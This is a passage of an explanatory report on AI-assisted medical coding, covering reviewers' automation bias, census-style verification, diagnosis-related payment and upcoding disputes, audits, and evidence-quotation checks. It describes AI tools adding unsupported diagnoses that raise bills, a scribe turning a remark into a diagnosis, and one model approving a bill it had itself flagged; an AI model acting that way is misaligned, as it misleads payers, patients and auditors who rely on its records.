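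Reviewers may also be unable to tell when advice has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 medical students to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did the students whose accuracy didn't change. A hospital may therefore learn little by asking its coders whether the tool is misleading them.

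*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, found that withholding doubtful AI answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives (missed cases). A coding model that leaves out low-confidence codes could likewise lead to more missed codes if coders take a missing code to mean that there is nothing to find.

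### Checking a code that is already there

Statistical offices faced this problem long before AI, because they employ people to code millions of census answers and others to check the codes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes two ways to check. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's code and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, the checker codes the answer without seeing the first code, and the office then compares the two codes.

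Lyberg measured how well dependent verification had worked in Sweden's 1965 census by having three skilled coders recode a sample. For one subsample, he reports these results:

| What the coders recorded | Errors before checking | Errors after checking | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to the head of the household (one digit) | 19 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry (three digits) | 80 | 53 | 34% |

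The checkers did worse on the harder code, where checking mattered most. Some of the remaining "errors" were codes that one of the three skilled coders had also chosen, so the checkers probably did somewhat better than the results suggest. But *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) later also reported poor checking, with checkers who see the original code missing at least half of the coding errors. In a similar task, people checking lists of housing units added only 81% of the missing units.

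This is the most direct evidence on how people review codes. People assigned the original codes, the vocabularies were simpler than ICD-10-CM, and nobody tested a free-text version. But the checkers did the same task as a coder reviewing D62.

Lyberg also concluded, surprisingly, that the better coders should code and the weaker ones should check. Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 20% of cases and another in 10%, and checkers from either group find half of the errors. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 10% of the codes will still be wrong. If they swap roles, only 5% will be. By the same reasoning, halving a model's error rate leaves as few errors as raising the share that its reviewers catch from 50% to 75%.

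Independent verification keeps the first code from influencing the reviewer, and the results are much easier to compare when they are codes rather than written summaries. A coder can code the bowel patient's record without seeing the model's answer, and a program can then compare the two lists. It would flag D62, which only the model assigned, and I48.91, which only the coder assigned, so the method finds omissions as well as wrong codes.

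Independent verification is expensive because someone has to code the whole record again. It also flags differences in coding policy that may not be mistakes on either side, like those between the two human teams in Shing and colleagues' study. It misses any error that the model and the coder both make. Lyberg cites tests of occupation coding in which the code chosen by a majority of independent coders was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. A hospital could reasonably use independent verification on a random sample and have its coders review the remaining records with the model's codes in view.

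### Visible slips and broken rules

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent experiment on reviewing AI suggestions, tested whether some errors are harder to notice than others. The 2,784 participants, recruited online, each saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted for a given year and "scope", an official category that separates a company's direct emissions from those of its electricity and its suppliers. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct, and the rules for deciding were at the bottom of every screen.

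| Planted error | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Figure that was in the table but broke the written rules | 31% |

Participants caught most errors that they could find by comparing the figure with the table, but missed most that required understanding a rule, even with the rule in front of them. The figure for one other table was correct, but seeing why required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

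The bowel patient's D62 belongs in the last row of the table. The haemoglobin result is in the record and seems to support the code, which is wrong only because of the rule on laboratory results. A trained coder knows the rules far better than someone who has read a three-screen tutorial, so a coder would probably catch more than 31% of these errors. The experiment used only ten tables, so each rate also depends heavily on the few that contained that kind of error.

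Beck and colleagues also required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. A coding program that demands a replacement for every deleted code would probably have a similar effect. This would be especially harmful for D62, because the code should be deleted without a replacement. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

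Written definitions can help a reviewer who has time to apply them. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 3,149 emails about software projects with six categories they had defined. The labels had scored an F1 of 0.74 to 1.00 in earlier tests. One researcher then checked 60 emails for each category the model had assigned and found that 8% to 53% of the labels were wrong, depending on the category (these figures come from the counts in the results table; the upper figure is 54% in the abstract).

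Because each category had a definition, the researcher could also state what had gone wrong. For example, the category for mentors' engagement excluded emails that only mentioned a mentor, but the model had often ignored that exclusion. The researchers wrote the exclusion into instructions for a second model, which then rejected many of the bad labels. An auditor who finds a series of unjustified D62 codes can do the same with the rule on laboratory results.

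The researcher read the model's explanation of each label while checking it, and Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the researcher's judgments. Nobody counted the errors that the researcher missed. The team also used its own categories, so the benefit came from having written definitions, whether or not an institution maintains them.

### Structured and plain explanations

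No study in this group tested official codes, but a few tested whether the form of an AI's answer affects how well people find errors in it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) showed 50 people answers to arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats, with one error planted in some of the answers. The table shows four of the formats.

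| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Saw an error in a correct answer | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People did best with plain reasoning, although slightly more of them preferred the format with a plan, so hospitals should not choose a format based on what reviewers prefer. The differences in accuracy are less certain than they look. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats, so people were not looking for the same errors in every format. Some percentages may also rest on little more than 20 judgements.

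Structure helped in another experiment. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph of the reasoning and 66.1% of the time with plain text. The graph let people explore how the steps were connected, whereas the structured formats in Lim and colleagues' study were fixed text. Structure may hinder reviewers when it only adds headings and parts to read, and help when it makes an argument easier to trace, which a code like D62 can't do on its own because it contains no argument.

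Length may also affect how well reviewers catch errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged a language model's answers to reasoning questions. When the answer was wrong, an estimated 25% of judgements were right for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. The study had only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so the content of a few questions could explain the pattern. The shortest answer had 42 words, so the result can't be extended to a three-character code.

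### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared how many errors reviewers catch when the same errors are written as official codes and as sentences. There are good reasons to expect coding to help reviewers and good reasons to expect it not to.

Trained coders might catch more errors when the output is coded. They see the same codes every day, each with an official definition and notes on what it excludes, so they can reject a code such as D62 by citing a rule. When they read a fluent sentence, they may instead judge it by whether it sounds right, which is a looser test. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that confident prose may make automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

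But codes also look final, because they leave out hints of doubt such as "in keeping with". They also keep some people from spotting errors they could have caught in plain language. The surgeon knows that she never diagnosed anaemia but may not recognise D62, and the patient almost certainly won't. *Large language models as medical code selectors* describes a test by Horsky and colleagues in which 23 clinicians coded simulated cases and only about half of their codes were appropriate. Showing the official name beside the code would let the surgeon see what it means, but she would still need to know the coding rules to judge many other entries.

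The difficulty of checking may matter more than the format itself. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more readily when its output is harder to verify. D62 may be easier than a sentence for a coder to verify and harder for a surgeon, so an experiment with only one of these groups could give a misleading answer. (How much it helps to show the reviewer the supporting passage is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

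A hospital could run the missing experiment by planting the same errors in two versions of each record's output, one in codes and one in sentences, and showing each reviewer only one version. Some errors should be unsupported diagnoses, like the anaemia, and others omissions, like the atrial fibrillation. The hospital would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every unsupported diagnosis.

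The number of errors needed depends on the size of the difference. If reviewers catch 50% of errors in one format and 65% in the other, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs this many judgements of planted errors in each format:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166

Ten coders who each judged 17 planted errors in each format would just reach that number. Because some coders are more careful than others, each coder's judgements are not fully independent, so recruiting twenty would be safer.

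## What happens when payment depends on the codes?

If the coder doesn't notice that the bowel patient's D62 is wrong, her hospital may earn more money. Medicare and many private insurers pay a set price for a hospital stay based on its payment group, known in the United States as a diagnosis-related group. Software assigns the group using the codes on the bill.

CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* assigns major bowel operations to groups 329 to 331. Group 329 is for patients with a major "complication or comorbidity" (a second illness alongside the main one), 330 is for those with an ordinary one, and 331 is for everyone else. D62 counts as an ordinary complication. Suppose an insurer pays $17,000 for group 331 and $25,000 for group 330, and none of the patient's other codes counts as a complication. D62 then adds $8,000 to her bill.

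A second complication at the same level wouldn't raise the price again, and in this example the atrial fibrillation that the model left out doesn't affect the price. A hospital that judged the model by revenue would treat the wrong code as a success and never notice the missing one.

Diagnoses affect payments differently when a patient has chosen a private Medicare plan. Medicare pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, using a formula that predicts next year's costs from the member's age, sex and current diagnoses, as Avalere Health's *CMS HCC Risk Adjustment Model 2019* explains. In simplified form:

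monthly payment = base rate × (score for age and sex + scores for diagnoses)

The part in brackets is the member's risk score. Suppose the base rate is $1,000 a month, the bowel patient's age and sex give her 0.50, and atrial fibrillation adds 0.30. The insurer receives $500 a month without the atrial fibrillation code and $800 with it, a difference of $3,600 a year. The insurer therefore has a good reason to look for the code, even though it made no difference to the hospital's bill.

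### Overcoding and undercoding

Overcoding means reporting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the record and the rules support. Undercoding means omitting or understating diagnoses that they do support. Adding D62 is overcoding, and omitting the atrial fibrillation is undercoding if it mattered during the stay. Competent coders can also differ without either being wrong. "Upcoding" usually means overcoding that raises a payment, and often suggests that it was deliberate. "Coding intensity" is a more neutral term for the number and severity of conditions a hospital or insurer reports for similar patients. It can rise through more overcoding or less undercoding.

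Payment affected coding long before language models did. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members of private Medicare plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had under traditional Medicare. They examined how a county's average risk score changed as more residents joined private plans. Joining a plan doesn't change the health of the county's population, so a rise in the average points to a change in coding.

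Hospitals also coded more stays at the highest intensity. Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, analysed nearly 38 million stays at 553 hospitals in five states and found that these stays rose by 41% from 2011 to 2019. After adjusting for changes in the patients, their length of stay and the hospitals, the researchers estimated that the rise would have been 13% without changes in coding, according to Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue*. Changes in coding therefore explain at most the other 28 points, about two-thirds of the rise, because some of that difference may reflect worsening in patients' health that the adjustments missed.

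### The $942 million claim

On September 24, 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 31 American health insurers, linked AI to an estimated $942 million in extra hospital costs for its members. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that the estimate covers 2024 and 2025, measured against 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million, about 70% of the total.

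The association's examples included patients who had major bowel surgery, like the patient in this invented case. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage in such patients rose by 55%, and diagnoses of acidosis, an excess of acid in the body, by 33%. Hospitals also recorded more anaemia without giving more blood transfusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association wrote that such secondary diagnoses may come from "single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI tools to find. The model in the invented case arrived at D62 in the same way.

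Luke Chalker, the association's head of data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools appear to play a role, which is a weaker claim than some headlines suggested. The association didn't establish that any particular diagnosis was improper.

### How the insurers measured coding intensity

The association published an earlier analysis in March, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for privately insured patients in plans with about 62 million members. They kept only types of admission with more than one price level and called an admission "complex" if its group included a complication or comorbidity.

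They then compared actual spending in 2024–2025 with what insurers would have spent if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. With only two price levels, the calculation is:

extra spending = admissions × rise in the complex share × price difference

If a hospital has 10,000 admissions, the share coded as complex rises from 50% to 54%, and a complex admission costs $8,000 more than any other, the extra spending is 10,000 × 0.04 × $8,000, or $3.2 million. This calculation separates the effect of coding from ordinary price increases, but it can't show why the share rose, because the result would be the same if patients really had become sicker.

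Wennberg and colleagues compared use of the code D62 with transfusions among women giving birth. They chose transfusions because insurers can reliably identify them in claims.

| Hospitals | What the researchers counted | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% with the fastest growth in complex admissions | Complex admissions | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| The other 90% | Complex admissions | 51.2% | 55.4% |
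| Those where D62 grew by more than 30% | Births with D62 | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| The same hospitals | Births with a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Those where D62 grew less or fell | Births with D62 | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| The same hospitals | Births with a transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The researchers picked the hospitals in the third row because their use of D62 had risen sharply, so the comparison with transfusions is more informative than the rise itself. If the extra patients had been bleeding as heavily as earlier ones, transfusions should have roughly tripled too, but they rose by only half.

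The fast-growing hospitals also started with about half the D62 rate of the others, so they may have been undercoding in 2022. If 8.2% is a reasonable rate, about half of their increase could be catching up. The other half took them well above the other hospitals.

Transfusions are a poor test of whether an individual D62 code is correct. Even in 2022, the fast-growing hospitals recorded D62 five times as often as they gave transfusions. A hospital coding leader told Gale, an editor at HealthLeaders, that under the guidelines a diagnosis can count if it needed evaluation or diagnostic work, even without treatment. A woman whose doctor diagnosed anaemia and ordered repeat blood tests could be correctly coded D62 without a transfusion. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* adds that hospitals often record this diagnosis, especially after caesareans.

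One insurer did check the medical records of births at a hospital system where the share coded D62 had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Its clinicians found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for anaemia. This is the strongest evidence in the March analysis, but it comes from a system the insurer picked as an extreme case. Wennberg and colleagues don't report how many records the insurer checked or which criteria it used. Coders don't have to test a doctor's diagnosis against such criteria, so part of the problem may be doctors who diagnosed anaemia too readily, or software that prompted them to.

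### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Wennberg and colleagues didn't know which bills AI had coded, so they inferred its role from the timing of the rise, its concentration in a few hospitals and the kinds of diagnosis involved. They also listed public announcements by hospitals and software companies. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of one facility whose complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the state. One facility can't show what AI does on average, and the others may have been using AI without announcing it.

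The timing of the increase fits AI adoption less well than the association suggests. Wennberg and colleagues date early adopters' more significant use of AI to 2024 and 2025. But by the last quarter of 2023, the share of complex admissions at the fastest-growing hospitals had already risen from 46.8% to 54.2%, more than half of the total increase. Hospitals may have adopted AI earlier than the surveys suggest or changed their coding for other reasons. Crespin et al. found a large shift before 2020, when human coders did most of the coding.

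In March, the association linked more aggressive coding to roughly $663 million of inpatient costs and $1.67 billion or more of outpatient costs. *BCBS study* by Becker's describes the inpatient figure as a national projection, so it isn't an earlier version of the $653 million that the association attributed to secondary diagnoses in September. For D62 in births alone, the association's article gives $22 million "in one year", but Wennberg and colleagues give the same amount for the whole study period.

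### The replies

The American Hospital Association told CNBC that the September analysis lacked the context needed to assess how AI tools affect care or spending. The association had already made its general case in its August *Fact Sheet* (2026), which states that hospital patients are older and have more chronic disease, simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, coding rules have changed, and hospitals audit their own codes.

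These changes could explain a slow rise across most hospitals, but they don't easily explain why complex admissions rose three times as much at a tenth of them. An ageing population can hardly explain why anaemia tripled among women giving birth.

The hospital association also cites a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But hospitals calculate this index from diagnosis-related groups, which depend on the codes. If a hospital added D62 to a thousand bills, its index would rise even if its patients were no sicker. The index therefore can't show whether the codes reflect sicker patients.

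In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that companies selling the tools blame the billing system and say the tools correct years of under-documentation. A provider expert similarly told the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA, 2026) that the increase shown in the March figures came from more accurate documentation.

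*Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, vice president of clinical affairs at the Blue Cross insurers' association, said there may be "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, but that others raise the payment without changing the patient's care.

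All the main parties have money at stake. The Blue Cross insurers pay the bills they are complaining about, and their association part-owns Blue Health Intelligence, which did the March analysis, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). The American Hospital Association represents the hospitals that receive the payments. Software companies advertise higher revenue, and Wennberg and colleagues quote one that promises hospitals five dollars for every dollar spent on its coding tool. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, citing Reuters, reports that the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026 and the hospital chain HCA expects to save roughly $400 million.

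Insurers also use software to push payments down. The American Hospital Association accuses some of "downcoding", in which an automated rule lowers the price of a claim without anyone reading the medical record. Chalker told CNBC that a clinician reviews every "clinical denial" at Blue Cross companies, though this may not cover every automatic price reduction. Downcoding is possible on a large scale because claims are coded. A program can pick out every bill with D62 and no transfusion, but denying all of them automatically would also reject correct diagnoses.

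Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term before it saves money (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Medicare also has a stake in this because it is the largest single payer for hospital care.

### What claims can and can't show

The insurers could detect the trend because every hospital reported anaemia with the same code. Without interpreting any free text, they could count millions of admissions, compare hospitals and find one system where the rate had risen eightfold.

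At the fast-growing hospitals, D62 codes rose from 40 to 123 per 1,000 births. At least four explanations could account for the 83 extra codes per 1,000 births, and the count alone can't show which of them are true.

| Explanation | Blood results across all patients | Records of the extra patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients became sicker | Worse than before | A diagnosis, with tests or treatment |
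| The hospital used to miss real cases | Unchanged | A diagnosis, with tests or treatment |
| Doctors now record a mild condition that doesn't affect care | Unchanged | A diagnosis, but no tests or treatment for it |
| The software codes low blood counts by itself | Unchanged | No doctor's diagnosis |

Blood results could distinguish the first explanation from the other three. They would be a better test than transfusions because they also show milder anaemia. Telling those three apart requires reading individual records. An auditor should also read some 2022 records without D62, because any undercoding that year would appear there as uncoded diagnoses.

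The third explanation is the hardest to resolve. A doctor may write "acute blood-loss anaemia" because a program suggested the phrase, and the diagnosis may be correct. But it belongs on the bill only if the condition affected the patient's evaluation, treatment, monitoring or length of stay. Wennberg and colleagues want to tie payment more closely to objective clinical signs and treatment. That would make false claims harder, but it would also give hospitals a financial reason to provide unnecessary treatment.

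### From the code back to the record

Medicare's audits of private plans start with codes and check them against medical records. *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined diagnoses that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama had submitted for its members. The auditors chose types of diagnosis with a high risk of error, sampled 271 "enrollee-years", each covering one member for one year, and checked whether the medical records supported the codes.

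The records did not support the codes in 247 of the 271 cases (91%), and Medicare had overpaid $769,195 for them, an average of about $3,100 each. From this sample, the inspector general estimated that Medicare had overpaid the insurer by at least $7 million for 2018 and 2019. The auditors chose cases where they expected to find mistakes, so the 91% shows that their targeting worked but is not an error rate for all the insurer's codes. Auditors could look for suspicious D62 codes in the same way, starting with patients who have no sign of treatment or further testing.

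CMS runs its own audit programme, called risk adjustment data validation. It selects members of a plan, asks the insurer for records that support the diagnoses behind their payments, and recalculates the payments without the unsupported diagnoses. CMS said in May 2025 that its completed audits for 2011 to 2013 had found overpayments of 5% to 8%. These figures are far below 91% partly because they measure a share of money across a broader group of members, many of whose diagnoses were correct.

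In the same announcement, CMS said it would expand its annual audits from about 60 plans to all of the roughly 550 eligible ones, and check up to 200 records per plan instead of 35. It planned to use AI to flag unsupported diagnoses for human coders to confirm. But in September 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down, on procedural grounds, the 2023 rule under which CMS intended to extrapolate from sampled records to a whole plan. In the Alabama audit, extrapolation raised the estimated overpayment from $769,195 to at least $7 million. If insurers have to repay only the errors in the sample, overcoding remains profitable even when auditors find most of it.

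These audits look mainly for overcoding. An insurer that fails to report a member's atrial fibrillation loses money, so Medicare has little financial reason to look for the omission. The patient may still suffer if her doctors rely on the incomplete list of diagnoses.

AI also makes the medical record a less independent check. An ambient scribe is a program that records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the doctor to review. Suppose the bowel patient's surgeon says her blood count "has dropped a bit, as we'd expect", and the scribe writes "acute blood-loss anaemia". If the surgeon signs the note without noticing the change, a second program can assign the code D62, and an auditor will find a doctor's diagnosis in the note to support it.

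A reviewer would need the conversation itself to find the mistake. But GAO found in July 2026 that some of these tools may not keep recordings or transcripts, which limits hospitals' ability to check their accuracy. It concluded that the accuracy of AI scribes and coding tools may be hard to verify and that their overall effect on health spending is uncertain. The tools could raise spending simply by capturing more diagnoses, and their mistakes could lead insurers to pay too much or too little.

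## Can each code be kept tied to its evidence?

If the model had been required to quote a doctor's diagnosis of anaemia before returning D62, it would have found nothing to quote. A hospital could require a supporting quotation for every code. Each log entry would then hold the code, the edition of the code list, the exact passage offered as support (the evidence span) and the rules the software checked. If the support was missing, the entry would record that the software had not reached a decision.

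### A contract for checking claimed codes

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for German medical bills. The system checks codes that a person or another program has already claimed.

The software first looks for the edition of the fee catalogue that was valid on the treatment date. If it finds none, or more than one, it stops without calling the language model. Otherwise it checks that each code is in that edition, that the total quantity is within the maximum, and that no two codes exclude each other. These checks resemble Medicare's edits and involve no language model.

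The model then receives one code at a time, with the case notes, the code's description and a list of details the notes must contain, such as the organ examined in an ultrasound scan. The model first copies out its evidence, then lists any missing details and explains its assessment. Finally, it chooses one of three verdicts: the notes support the code, the notes contradict it, or a required detail is missing.

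Next, at the evidence gate, the software searches the notes for each quotation and discards any that does not appear there word for word. If a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" has no quotation left, the software replaces it with "decision basis incomplete" and keeps the original verdict in the log. A verdict that a detail is missing needs no quotation.

Finally, the software gives the whole bill the first outcome in this table that applies to any part of it.

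| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Not supported | The bill breaks a quantity or exclusion rule, or the notes contradict a code |
| Not evaluable | The edition is unclear, a code is not in it, the model gave no usable answer, or a verdict has no valid quotation |
| Insufficient documentation | The notes lack a required detail |
| Supported | All the rule checks passed and every code has a valid quotation |

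Hölter and colleagues call this design "fail-closed", because a failure at any step blocks approval.

### D62 under the contract

Suppose the bowel patient goes home on November 10, 2026. The software selects the October 2026 edition and finds D62 in it, with no conflict with her other codes. The hospital must also have written down what D62 requires: a provider's diagnosis of anaemia from acute blood loss, and a sign that the condition mattered during the stay. If her other codes are supported, the outcome depends on the model's answer about D62.

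| Model's verdict | Quotation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's diagnosis is missing | None needed | Insufficient documentation |
| Supported | None | Not evaluable |
| Supported | "Acute blood-loss anaemia", which is nowhere in the record | Not evaluable |
| Supported | "Haemoglobin 9.0 g/dL", from the laboratory results | Supported |

With any of the first three answers, the code is rejected. With the fourth, it passes the check because the quotation is genuine, but the mistake is much easier to see, since a coder who knows the rule on laboratory results can reject D62 after reading one line instead of searching the whole record. The hospital could also accept only quotations from notes that a provider has signed, which would exclude the laboratory table but not a surgeon's note that repeats the number.

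A result of "insufficient documentation" should not automatically trigger a request to the surgeon for the missing diagnosis. The coding rules give no reason to ask in this patient's case, and the hospital would be prompting a doctor to add a diagnosis that raises the bill.

### Fewer false approvals, at a cost

Hölter and colleagues tested the contract on 36 invented cases and an invented catalogue of 14 codes modelled on the German fee schedule. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases, and two of the researchers revised them. Nine bills deserved approval and 27 did not. Four open models, run locally, assessed each case both under the contract and with a single prompt containing the notes, the rules and the whole catalogue.

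| Model | Correct outcomes (of 36), single prompt | Correct outcomes, contract | False approvals (of 27), single prompt | False approvals, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 19 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

The contract helped MedGemma most, cutting its false approvals from 14 to 5. Two other models became less accurate. All eight of Gemma's errors under the contract either withheld approval from a good bill or gave the wrong reason for withholding it. A hospital may prefer these errors to false claims, but Gemma made no false approvals with the single prompt either, so the contract only added work for this model.

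The evidence gate caused some of that work. It overturned 21 of roughly 630 verdicts, and 19 of those 21 had been right. In one case, the notes said that no examination took place. Gemma correctly judged that the notes contradicted the claimed examination but supplied no quotation, so the gate changed the verdict from "not supported" to "not evaluable". In this test, a missing quotation reflected careless quoting far more often than a wrong verdict.

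The list of required details was more useful. With it, the four models together recognised missing information in 44 of 56 assessments, compared with 29 without it. Such lists need careful wording. For example, the entry for a wound is "small, superficial, uncomplicated", which doesn't make clear whether the notes must mention all three.

Having software work out the final outcome also prevented contradictions. With the single prompt, Qwen3 14B reported that one claimed code was not in the catalogue but approved the bill anyway. Under the contract, the unknown code made the bill "not evaluable".

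The researchers ran each model only once, and a real catalogue might be too long for a single prompt, which could change the comparison. No human reviewers took part, so the test shows that the contract produces records an auditor can inspect, but not that auditors find more errors with them.

### Declining to answer

Under the contract, the system declines when evidence is missing, but developers more often have a model decline when its confidence is low. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes a model for fast decisions, distinguishes two ways of doing this, and a system can use both. In deferral, the software sends a case to a person if the model's confidence falls below a threshold. In explicit abstention, "I don't know" is one of the model's possible answers, and the model learns in training when to choose it.

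Two figures describe the result:

coverage = codes accepted automatically ÷ all codes

selective risk = wrong codes accepted automatically ÷ codes accepted automatically

Suppose a model assigns 1,000 codes. At a threshold of 0.90, the software accepts 700, of which 21 are wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 3%. At 0.97, it accepts 400, of which 4 are wrong. Selective risk falls to 1%, but coders must review 600 codes instead of 300. A supplier that advertises only the 1% leaves out this extra review work.

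A confidence threshold that works for one model may be useless for another. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compares how people and language models labelled material about teaching. Agreement was 54 percentage points higher for Claude Opus's high-confidence labels than for its low-confidence ones, so a threshold would separate good labels from doubtful ones. GPT-4o's reported confidence never exceeded 0.9, so a threshold set at that level would have sent every label to a person.

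Confidence also can't replace evidence. A model might give D62 a confidence of 99% because the patient probably is anaemic. No sensible confidence threshold would block that code, but requiring the model to quote a doctor's diagnosis could.

### Finding the passages that coders would choose

To test whether models select good evidence, researchers need to know which passages coders would select. The MDACE dataset provides this for 302 hospital admissions. One team of professional coders marked enough text to justify each code, and a second team marked all the evidence in some of the same records. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,499 marked passages, with an average length of about two words. Some make little sense alone, such as "in the distant past", the only text one coder marked for a history of smoking.

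Beckh and colleagues tested models of the older design, which have one output per code and can't write quotations, so software scored every word in the record by its estimated influence on the code and selected the highest-scoring words. The test covered 586 pieces of evidence in 61 discharge summaries. In about 80% of cases, the best model's selection shared at least one word, or part of a word, with the coders' evidence. Exact matches were much rarer. Two of the researchers compared the selections that had no overlap with the coders' evidence, without seeing the context, and judged that 46% had the same meaning.

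The models sometimes selected drugs as well as diagnoses, such as "acyclovir" along with "shingles". A drug is weak evidence because doctors may prescribe it for several conditions. For D62, a model might select iron tablets that the patient was taking before her operation.

The comparison left out codes that the models had assigned wrongly, because coders mark no evidence for codes they don't assign. It therefore can't show what evidence a model would give for an unjustified D62, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

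Training a model on marked evidence can improve both its codes and its quotations. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on 200,000 short passages paired with codes, then on 248 full records, from which it learned to write the evidence before the code. On MDACE, the model reached an F1 of 57.2, compared with 47.0 for the same model trained on about 120,000 full records without marked evidence. Its quotations overlapped with the coders' evidence by at least one word in 74.5% of cases, and in 54.2% the two passages shared more than half of their combined words.

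In one case, the evidence showed a gap in the reference coding. A woman sprained her wrist when she hit a pole while playing tennis. The reference listed only the sprain, but the model also coded the collision and the sport, quoting "hitting her arm on a pole" and "playing tennis". The scoring counted both extra codes as wrong. A reviewer with the quotations can see at once that both facts are in the record, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues argue that the guidelines call for both codes.

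A quotation requirement will also block correct codes if the software doesn't have the whole record. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used a language model to look for evidence for about 1.77 million codes from MIMIC-IV, and it found none for 20.6% of them. Much of the evidence was probably in documents the model didn't have, because that collection has only discharge summaries, though some of the codes may have been wrong, or the model may have missed the evidence. A hospital that gave its software only the summaries could still expect it to leave out many correct codes.

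### Quotations that don't match the record

The span-trained model copied 98.9% of its quotations word for word from the record and usually made small changes to the rest.

| Model's quotation | Text in the record | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Macrosytosis" | "Macrocytosis" | Spelling |
| "emia" | "anemia" | Missing letters |
| "fell from a ladder" | "fall from ladder" | Grammar |
| "ventricular fibrillation" | "vtach/vfib arrest" | Expanded abbreviation |

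A strict gate would reject three of these, although a reader could easily find each passage. It might accept "emia", because a simple text search finds those letters inside both "anemia" and "leukemia". Hölter and colleagues acknowledge that even a single matching letter can pass their gate. Requiring whole words and recording each quotation's position would prevent the worst of these errors. Ignoring capitals and punctuation is also fairly safe, but a gate that allowed any one-character difference would match "type 1 diabetes" to "type 2 diabetes".

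How often software fails to locate a quoted passage depends heavily on the system. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026), models flagged passages on insurers' web pages for human review. The software could not locate the quoted passage for 4,631 of 35,998 flagged items (12.9%).

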